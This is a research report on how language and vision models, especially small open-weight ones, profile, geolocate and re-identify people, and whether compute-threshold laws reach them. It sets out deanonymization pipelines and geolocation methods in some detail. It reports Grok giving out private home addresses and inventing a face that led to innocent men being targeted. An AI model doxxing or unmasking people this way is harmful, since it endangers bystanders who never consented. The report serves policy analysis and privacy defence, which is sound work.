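# Regulating re-identification, geolocation and profiling by small open-weight AI models

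## What inference capabilities, small open-weight models and compute thresholds are

Language models can often work out who wrote a text, or the writer's age and income. Models that read images can work out where someone took a photograph. Some of these models are small enough for anyone to download and run on one computer, while the best-known AI safety laws apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

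*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, which the researchers invented to avoid exposing anyone. A person on a pseudonymous forum complains about an intersection on their commute: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." In a hook turn, a driver turning right first pulls over to the left and waits, and drivers associate the manoeuvre with Melbourne. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, placed the writer in Melbourne and cited the hook turn as its reason. On real Reddit profiles, GPT-4's first guess about the writer was right about 85% of the time.

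An inference capability is the ability to deduce facts about a person that the input does not state. Engineers also use "inference" to mean simply running a trained model. Inferring facts about a person differs from memorisation, the older privacy worry about language models. Models sometimes repeat pieces of their training data word for word, and those pieces can include a stranger's personal details. Memorisation can only expose what was in the training data, whereas inference works on any text that someone pastes in, including text written this morning. To locate the commuter, GPT-4 needed a stored fact about Melbourne's traffic but none about the commuter. The facts that a model holds in its parameters and can use without searching are called its parametric knowledge.

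Staab and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained their results. They took the 720 longer comments in their Reddit data, cut the last 50 tokens from each (a token is a word or a piece of one), and had the models continue the text. They then read every continuation that came close to the original and found two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme. They could not run the test on Anthropic's Claude models, and it can miss looser kinds of recall, but the results make it unlikely that the models were simply reciting memorised text.

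### Profiling, geolocation and re-identification

Profiling means inferring attributes of a person, such as age, income, health or beliefs. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines it a little more broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as their location or movements. If the commuter is identifiable, placing them in Melbourne is profiling under that definition.

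Geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as using visual cues alone, so reading the coordinates that a phone writes into the image file does not count. Geolocation can help with disaster response, but also with stalking.

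Re-identification means linking a text or record without a name to a named person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into two steps. The attacker first profiles the anonymous person from their writing, then looks for a known person who matches the profile. Profiling is also a harm in its own right. Researchers measure the attacker's success by precision, the share of guesses that are right, and recall, the share of findable people the attacker finds. An attacker can raise precision by not guessing when unsure, but this lowers recall.

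Much of the data at risk is pseudonymised, meaning that it no longer contains names but can still be linked to a person using additional information. The GDPR's definition requires the data holder to keep that information separately. This offers less protection when an outsider can assemble equivalent information from the open web.

### Why most people have been hard to find

The matching step can work with very little data. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes how Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex. Hospital data that many US states collected and shared often included ZIP code, birth date and sex but not names, so anyone with both files could join them and find a named person's diagnoses.

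Cambridge had 54,805 voters but 365,000 possible combinations of ZIP code, birth date and sex (5 ZIP codes, 2 sexes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 birth years). Most combinations therefore matched no voter, and many of the rest matched only one. Using 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that these three details were likely to single out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. She called such a combination of details a quasi-identifier.

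The 87% is famous and may well be too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap, because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method. He also found that the result depends almost entirely on knowing the exact birthday. With only the year of birth, the share of people who are unique drops from 63% to 0.2%. Typically, an American under 50 belongs to a group of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and birth year. If births fall evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other 199 has your birthday is

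(364/365)¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.58

which is close to Golle's national figure.

This matters for language models because people's posts reveal their rough age far more often than their birthday. A model that infers someone's city, sex and approximate age has narrowed the list of candidates but has not identified the person. But free text usually contains other details, such as a trade, a degree or an unusual hobby. Two unrelated details that each fit one person in fifteen would reduce a group of 200 to about one.

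So it has long been possible to find many people who thought they were anonymous, but usually nobody bothered. This protection is called practical obscurity, which means that finding the person is possible but takes too much effort. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised the idea in 1989 in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, a case about a request for the FBI's criminal-history summary on a man named Charles Medico. The Court rejected the requesters' argument that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose because the events in such a summary were already public. It found "a vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might turn up in courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerised summary in one place. The government had used the phrase "practical obscurity" for what the summary would destroy.

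Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) wrote in *The Case for Online Obscurity* that internet users rely on obscurity for their privacy perhaps more than on anything else, and that courts and lawmakers had largely ignored it. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have now removed this protection for pseudonymous accounts. They say the models pick up the same clues as a skilled investigator, but much more cheaply. If they are right, the harm comes from making an old ability cheap, so a regulator who watches for abilities beyond those of human experts is watching for the wrong thing.

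### What makes a model small and open

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its data well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where users send in text and get text back, so it can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of those controls over a copy on someone else's machine. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, stresses that nobody can recall such copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put the capability lag between open models and the leading closed models at less than a year.

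People who download a model can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at one task or alter its behaviour. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write better legal summaries, or to stop refusing requests for a stranger's address. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it usually takes around 1% of the computing used in the original training.

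In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers. This gives the small model part of the large model's ability without repeating that model's training.

Quantisation makes a model take up less memory by rounding its parameters, so that each one needs fewer bits. The memory a model needs for its parameters is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

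A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published models. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and a model with 30 billion parameters shrinks from 60 gigabytes to 15. Running a model requires somewhat more memory, because the computer also needs room for the text it is processing, and rounding the parameters to 4 bits loses some accuracy. An ordinary laptop can still hold the 7-billion-parameter model, and a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold the 30-billion-parameter one. For much the same reason, *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, sets the limit for "low-compute" models at 30 billion parameters, which is a convenient definition of a small model.

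### Training compute, and why laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is a total, not a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ over a week.

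For language models, researchers use a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

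Take Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta that Staab and colleagues included in their tests. Meta trained its 7 billion parameters on about 2 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

That training run would take about 440 A100 chips a week at full speed. It uses less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and at that rate this one would cost under $60,000.

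Training compute depends on more than model size, since a developer can raise C by training a small model on more text. The formula leaves out the compute used on a larger model from which a developer distils a small one. It also leaves out running the model after training, which takes only about two operations per parameter per token. The longest Reddit profiles in the tests by Staab and colleagues ran to about 3,000 tokens. Processing one with Llama 2 7B takes around 4 × 10¹³ operations, so the compute used to train the model would be enough to process two billion of them.

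A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds because more compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. They add that a developer can calculate the figure cheaply and estimate it before training starts, so duties can apply before the model exists. Developers can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because that generally makes the model worse. The companies that rent out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups and applies to firms that can afford to comply.

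Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts capability, which in turn predicts risk, and each of these relationships is imprecise. They want regulators to use it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. They also say privacy infringement is a risk regardless of training compute, and they would address it through duties on all general-purpose models. Puri argues that protections built around high-compute models leave serious gaps for small ones, and that these extend beyond privacy to areas such as fraud and disinformation. Both papers give reasons to doubt that a compute threshold alone could deal with a small model that profiles strangers.

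Three kinds of rules might apply to such a model. Frontier regimes place duties on the developers of the most capable models, usually identified by a compute threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that these regimes leave largely open who may obtain the capability downstream. Data protection law, such as the GDPR, governs how companies, public bodies and, with exceptions, private individuals handle information about identifiable people, whichever tool they use. Use-based rules restrict particular products and acts, such as selling software for tracking people down or using it to stalk someone, whatever the model's size. Only frontier regimes normally depend on scale, which raises the question of whether they can address harms that small models can also cause.

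## Naming the harm: who identifies, locates or profiles whom

A stalker and an advertiser can run the same model on the same photograph, and a law that stops one may not affect the other. Five test cases make such differences concrete so that rules can be checked against them.

| Test case | What the attack takes | Who suffers | One accurate guess or many cheap ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stalker:** a private person looking for one individual | A few of the target's photos or posts, a chatbot or downloaded model, patience, little skill | The target, or whoever lives at a wrong address | One accurate guess |
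| **Profiling business:** a company inferring traits of many people | Messages, posts or purchases in bulk, a model connected to a database, an ordinary software team | Customers and strangers who get worse prices or refusals | Many cheap guesses |
| **Vendor:** a company selling an identification or geolocation product built on a small model | Training images or collected posts, a model to adapt, engineering skill that the buyers then don't need | Anyone the buyers look for | Either, depending on the buyer |
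| **Dataset publisher:** an organisation releasing "anonymised" records that others re-identify | The records, public information to match them against, moderate skill | The people in the records | Many cheap attempts, of which a few succeed |
| **State agency:** officials unmasking critics | Posts from many platforms, official records that nobody else has, paid staff | Critics, their families, people mistaken for critics | Cheap guesses to pick targets, an accurate one to act |

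A model that is usually wrong may still be good enough for a stalker, who needs only one correct guess and can check several. If the model suggests ten streets, the stalker can look at each one in Google Street View. But a stalker who already knows the target's city gains nothing from a model that can only name the city.

A profiling business only needs its guesses to beat chance by enough to cover their cost across a million customers, so it doesn't have to be right about any particular person. Each customer may lose very little and will seldom learn why.

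People do not object to all such guesses. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences a model had drawn from their chat histories. On average, the users were more curious than upset. They objected to inferences that misrepresented them, and to some accurate ones they thought the system did not need. They were also much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them.

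Those 18 people had at least chosen to use the chatbot. In most of the test cases, the victim is a bystander, a term Mireshghallah and Li (2025) use in *Position* for someone whose information another person feeds to a model or looks up with one. Bystanders haven't accepted any terms of service and have no settings page where they can opt out. The harm can also go beyond privacy. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, and pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

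The dataset publisher is an unusual test case because it isn't the attacker. A hospital may remove the names from its records in good faith, and someone else may match the records to people years later. Sweeney needed two files with the same three columns to do this, but a language model can also work from free text such as interview transcripts. Running the model costs so little that an attacker can try every record and keep only the matches that look certain.

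### Incidents from 2024 to 2026

None of the incidents below is a confirmed case of a small open-weight model identifying or locating a victim. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes the closest one, which involves a surveillance tool. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators were writing sales pitches for the tool. According to the pitches, it would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, find calls to protest about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities.

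One operator used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, run through Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight model from Meta that fits on an ordinary laptop, and Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the tool. The pitches also describe finding conversations and protests, which is less than identifying the people behind anonymous accounts.

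OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish status reports on campaigns against dissidents. The status reports mentioned the use of AI for monitoring and profiling. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and both names cover models of very different sizes, so the teams may not have used small ones.

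OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes more direct attempts at unmasking. One user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers.

Vendors are easier to document because they advertise. A website called YouTube-Tools offered, for about $20 a month, to collect a person's YouTube comments and guess where they lived and what their politics were. 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* reported in May 2025 that the site used a modified model from the French company Mistral. The developer said the service was for police, but anyone with a credit card and an email address could sign up. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, some of them small, so this could be a case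 of a vendor profiling people with a small open-weight model, but the model's size is unknown.

GeoSpy, a product of the Boston firm Graylark Technologies, estimates where a photo was taken from clues such as vegetation, architecture and the distance between buildings. Its users needed very little training to do what professional investigators can take years to learn. Members of the public used it for months, and 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reports that some of them asked for help with stalking specific women. The founder pushed back against these requests, and the company closed public access after 404 Media asked him for comment.

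Graylark has since renamed the tool Raven, and police in Los Angeles and the sheriff's office in Miami-Dade have bought access. Cox (2026) reports in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* that Raven can now match a photo of a room to a particular home, using sites such as Zillow and Airbnb. It is unknown whether Raven's model is small.

The best-known incidents with individual victims involve Grok, a chatbot that xAI runs on its own servers. In November 2025 the media personality Dave Portnoy posted a photo of his vandalised front lawn, and someone asked Grok where it was. Grok replied with a street address in Florida. *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* (Wilkins) reports that X's counter showed over 1.3 million views and that the address seemed to match the yard in Street View. But Portnoy had posted the photo under his own name, and the *Wall Street Journal*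 had covered his purchase of the house, so Grok may have looked up the address rather than inferred it from the photo.

In a follow-up test without pictures, Harrison Dupré found that Grok would give out private individuals' addresses with very little prompting, sometimes just a name and the word "address" (*Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*). Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, recounts that Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people, and connects the problem to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details. Grok retrieved these addresses rather than inferring them, so a rule about inference capabilities could miss the problem entirely.

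In two criminal cases against accused stalkers, AI allegedly helped to expose or humiliate the victim rather than to find them. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports that a Massachusetts man is accused of building a chatbot modelled on a professor, which gave out her real address. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes a case involving fake nude images of a student.

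Small models have some of the necessary ability. The security company McAfee ran more than 21,000 public travel photos through two free models. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Thanks to AI, your vacation photos may be helping scammers target you* (2026), Gemma 3 27B named the right city and country for 87% of them and Qwen3 VL 30B for 91%. Qwen3 VL 30B is right at the 30-billion-parameter limit for a small model. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Powered Image Analysis Enables Scammers to Infer Photo Locations and Personalize Attacks* (2026) says that scammers exploit this ability, but the test behind it supports only the claim that they could.

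The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that small models do no harm, because misuse of closed models is much easier to see. Grok posts its answers publicly on X, and OpenAI can inspect what its users type. Someone running a model on a laptop leaves no such record. OpenAI learnt about the Llama code only because the code's developer used ChatGPT to debug it. OpenAI also competes with the makers of open-weight models, so other sources would be useful, but few others can see this kind of activity.

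### When the guess is wrong

In January 2026 a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users on X asked Grok to "unmask" him, and Grok generated a face. The image spread with the name Steve Grove, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from. Angry strangers then targeted at least two men called Steve Grove who had nothing to do with the shooting, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

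Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details. A face-search engine, such as the one for which European regulators have fined Clearview AI, could only match an enhanced picture to people who happened to resemble the invented face.

Outdated facts cause similar trouble. *Privacy concerns raised* (Cluley, 2025) notes that in the test of Grok with 33 names, seven more answers were former addresses. Anyone who went to all 17 current and former addresses would have reached the wrong household seven times.

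Errors add up fastest when someone screens a large group for something rare. Suppose that 100,000 accounts include 100 protest organisers, and that a model is right 95% of the time about organisers and about everyone else. It will flag 95 organisers, plus 5% of the other 99,900 people, which is 4,995. The precision is then

95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

About 98% of the people on the agency's list would be there by mistake. An agency that wanted to prosecute organisers would have to check the list first, but one that wanted to frighten people out of protesting might use it unchecked.

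### Lawful uses of the same ability

Journalists work out where photographs were taken to check whether their captions are accurate. The investigative group Bellingcat has tested AI models at this, with mixed results. In one example published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, OpenAI's o4-mini-high found the right street in a photo with skyscrapers, while the newer GPT-5 chose the wrong country. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) tested seven models on the location, date and source of ten press photos, and none answered consistently well. Those models are now old, but a newsroom would still have to check a newer model's answer.

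Geolocation can help in disaster response, where photos posted online can show rescuers which places need help. Grainge and colleagues add navigation and geography teaching as uses. In child-protection work, a picture of a room may be the only clue to where an abused child is. Raven's ability to match rooms to homes would be valuable there, and this is probably the strongest argument for letting anyone build such a tool.

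Privacy testers have to carry out the attack they are testing for. A hospital that wants to know whether its records are safe to publish has to try to re-identify them, preferably with the best model an attacker could get. Monteiro and colleagues likewise had to generate intrusive inferences to show people what a chatbot could infer about them. If a law banned re-identification without an exception for testing, dataset publishers would lose the most direct way to find out before release whether their records can be re-identified.

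### Three questions to ask of every rule

These cases suggest three questions. Does the rule reach the actor, can anyone detect a breach, and what lawful use does it stop?

Whether a regulator can act against someone who causes harm depends mostly on who they are. A profiling business or a vendor has customers and a bank account, so a regulator can find and fine it. The police can arrest a stalker, but usually only after the harm, and a foreign state agency can ignore the regulator. To prevent harm by stalkers and foreign agencies, a rule may have to apply to the developer that publishes the weights, the vendor that sells the tool or the website that holds the posts. A regulator can also reach the publisher of an anonymised dataset, even if it can't reach the attacker who re-identifies people in it.

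Detecting misuse depends on whether anyone keeps records. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists US officers accused of misusing police cameras, including one in Indianapolis who allegedly tracked his ex-wife more than 1,000 times using a colleague's login. Investigators can count searches like these when the system logs them, but if the same officer ran an open-weight model on photos at home, there might be no log.

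Which lawful uses a rule affects depends on how broadly it is drawn. When Graylark closed GeoSpy to the public, it shut out would-be stalkers and presumably reporters and aid workers too, while police could still buy access. Grainge and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model is harder to restrict in this way because it has so many other uses. A rule meant to remove geolocation from such a model altogether would also affect people who only want a caption for a holiday photo.

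## Testing re-identification and profiling from text

Small language models can already profile people from their writing, though they make more mistakes than the best large ones. Identifying an anonymous writer by name is harder, and the published tests of this use models that are closed, very large or of unstated size.

### Profiling

The 2023 experiment by Staab and colleagues set the pattern for later tests. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled them for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They did the labelling themselves to protect the users' personal data, which took about 112 hours. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for three guesses per attribute, with the most likely first. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and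 at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Among the open-weight models, Llama 2 scored 66% with 70 billion parameters and 51% with 7 billion, its smallest version.

The average mixes easy attributes with hard ones. GPT-4 identified sex correctly 98% of the time and income 62.5% of the time. More than a quarter of the labels concern sex, and random guessing would get about half of those right. Location is a better test because the model has to name a place without a list to choose from. GPT-4 named the correct place 86% of the time.

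These figures measure agreement with the researchers' reading of the profiles. A user who lied about their age would have misled both the researchers and the model. The researchers saw more than the models, including the name of the forum where each comment appeared, and they could use a search engine for the harder cases. When two of them labelled the same 246 attributes, they agreed on 222. GPT-4 was also tested on a separate set of tweets that came with each writer's gender, and it identified the gender correctly for 1,715 of 1,900 people.

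Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 did the task 240 times as fast as a human labeller and at a hundredth of the cost. Few of the models refused the task. Google's refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, and Llama 2 never refused.

To avoid publishing real profiles, the researchers released 525 synthetic comments for others to test on. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, ran a range of models on them before trying out a defence. Without the defence, the models guessed correctly this often:

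| Model | Parameters | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 54.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 71.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the model that appeared in the code of the Chinese surveillance tool, reached 80% of GPT-4o's score. The 3-billion-parameter model scored only three points lower and would take up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which is small enough for a phone. The synthetic comments were harder for GPT-4 than the real profiles were, and it scored 73.7% on them, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

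Small models also do much better on some attributes than on others. Yan and colleagues found that, on synthetic comments, Llama 2 13B correctly inferred place of birth 84% of the time and location 74% of the time, but education only 16%. In re-identification, a city narrows the list of candidates far more than a level of schooling does.

All the small models in the table are from 2024 or earlier. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same comments, including the newer Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, the larger model did better. Across families, size did not reliably predict performance. Gemma 4 12B did better than Qwen3 14B, and Llama 2 13B did worse than several smaller models. Models trained on more text tended to do better, although they differed in other ways too. The grading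 may partly explain Gemma's lead, because Gemma 4 12B graded the free-text answers, including its own.

An accuracy of 57% would be poor evidence against any one person, but it could be enough for the profiling business in the test cases.

### From a profile to a name

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested re-identification end to end, from anonymous posts to a named person. In their simplest attack, they took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user, and asked it to identify the person. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly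 $1.50 to $6.

Success depended on what people had written about. The same kind of agent found 13 of 25 Reddit users who had posted about academic life, but only 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice. Many of the career posts discussed software engineering in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project.

An agent that searches the open web is difficult to study because nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack, which has four stages, and ran it on fixed sets of accounts. In the main test, the attacker starts with a named person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

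In the first stage, extraction, a language model profiles each person by condensing everything their account has posted into a short description of their work, education, interests and so on. In the search stage, an embedding model turns each description into a long list of numbers, giving similar numbers to descriptions with similar meanings. A computer can compare these lists quickly, so it can pick out the accounts closest to the target without a language model having to read all 89,000.

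In the next stage, which Lermen and colleagues call reasoning, a language model reads the shortlist and either picks the most likely account or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the pick. The last stage, calibration, gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches below a cut-off.

They ran the attack for 987 LinkedIn profiles. The table gives recall, the share of these people whose accounts the attacker found, at two levels of precision:

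| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 45.1% recall is less reliable than it looks. It amounts to 445 people, and 99% precision allows only four wrong names, so one or two more errors would change the result substantially. A separate analysis of how pool size affects the attack found 33% recall at 99% precision with the full pool, which is still far above the older method's recall.

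The older method comes from Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who in 2008 matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It was at a disadvantage here because it could compare only 332 fixed attributes, such as a city or a programming language, and missed any unusual detail outside that list. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison using the Netflix ratings. Each method was given a few slightly altered ratings from one person and had to find that person among 1,000 users. With two ratings, GPT-5 found 79% of people, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three found at least 97%. The advantage of language models is therefore much greater with free text than with tables.

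People who write more are also easier to re-identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the Reddit posts of 9,781 film fans into two profiles per person and tried to match the profiles using only what they said about films. At 90% precision, they correctly matched the profiles of 3% of people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

The language and embedding models they name in these pipelines are all closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The results show what an attacker can do with a paid account, but not what the same attacker could do with a downloaded model.

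### When most people have no match

In the tests so far, everyone the attacker was looking for was in the pool of candidates. A real attacker doesn't know whether a target is in the pool. Many people on LinkedIn, for example, have never used Hacker News, and the correct answer for them is "no match".

Suppose that an attacker runs 1,000 queries, that each has a match, and that the result is 550 right guesses and 61 wrong ones. The precision is

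550 ÷ (550 + 61) ≈ 90%

Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 people have a match, and that the attacker makes wrong guesses at the same rate as before. There will still be 61 wrong guesses, but only 55 right ones:

55 ÷ (55 + 61) ≈ 47%

The same attack now gets more than half of the names wrong. Screening accounts to find protest organisers fails for the same reason.

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula, which can be written as

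precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of queries that have a match and R is recall. W is the share of queries with a match for which the attacker names the wrong account, and F is the share of queries without a match for which the attacker names any account. Setting π = 0.1, R = 0.55 and W = F = 0.061 gives the 47% above.

An attacker who expects few matches can raise the cut-off and guess less often. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 5,000 Reddit users who had a match in the pool and 5,000 who did not. They calculate that if only one query in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still find at least 9% of the users who have one, at 90% precision.

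A test on 5,000 people is too small to establish that claim. If one query in 10,000 has a match and recall is 9%, a million queries produce nine right guesses, so a precision of 90% allows only one wrong guess. A single false alarm among the 5,000 unmatched users would have implied a rate of 200 per million, so the calculation must rest on a cut-off that produced none. But zero false alarms in 5,000 tries is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 600 per million, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

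The attack is much more precise when matches are more common. If one person in ten has a match, 10,000 queries at the same cut-off would give about 90 right guesses and, even at the pessimistic rate, about 15 wrong ones, for a precision of around 85%. An attacker can often find a pool where matches are this common, for example by searching a company's internal forum for the accounts of its own staff.

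Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, also included people with no match. They tested whether a chatbot company could recognise its customers when they returned through a service that hides their identity. They treated the first three-quarters of the conversations as known and the last quarter as anonymous, then matched the two sets with a closed embedding model. They set the cut-off for a match so that the attacker would wrongly link 10% of people with no earlier history to a known customer at least once.

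At that setting, the attacker correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of users of AI coding tools, but the sample had only about 30 people. Among 500 to 1,500 users of general chatbots, the figure was at most about 10%. If known and unknown users were equally common, the attacker would falsely link about one chatbot user for every one it linked correctly. The attack worked at least some of the time even though the typical conversation contained only about 50 words from the user.

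### Interviews and search histories

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. The day after the release, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told the company that she could identify some of the scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that 24 of the scientists had mentioned published work, and that a language model with web search found the publication for six of them. Some of these publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

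Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists and counted nine correct matches and two wrong ones. Both counts are uncertain because the researchers had no list of the real names and had to check the matches by hand. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

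Ko and colleagues tested re-identification on search histories that AOL released in 2006. From a very large number of histories, they chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web search made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm. They also built 20 cases in which an anonymous record and a second source described the same person. When they asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 still linked the record to the right person in 16 of the 20 cases. Users could therefore re-identify someone without meaning to.

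None of these studies could measure how many people the attacker had missed. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) solved this problem by starting with known people. It used 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum, where they had identified themselves and linked to web pages about their work. A language model collected facts from those pages and wrote a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work. Wen and Li removed direct identifiers from the interviews, then asked nine models, in 15 configurations, to name each interviewee. The configurations differed in whether the model could search the web and how much it reasoned. Wen and Li hid the original Reddit forum from the search results.

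The best five configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The scoring counted an interview as solved if any of the names a model offered was right, which would suit a stalker who can check several suspects. An attacker who wants one reliable name can keep only the guesses that the model marks as high-confidence. For the six strongest configurations, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

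Every model that Wen and Li tested both with and without web search did better with it. Even without it, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees from facts stored in their parameters. In nearly half of their successes with search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash used the web to confirm a guess, putting the right name into a query before any search result could have supplied it.

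Finding the right page was harder than identifying the person from it. No configuration retrieved a page naming the interviewee in more than 53% of cases. When they did retrieve such a page, every configuration identified the person more than 88% of the time, except Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, which did so 80% of the time.

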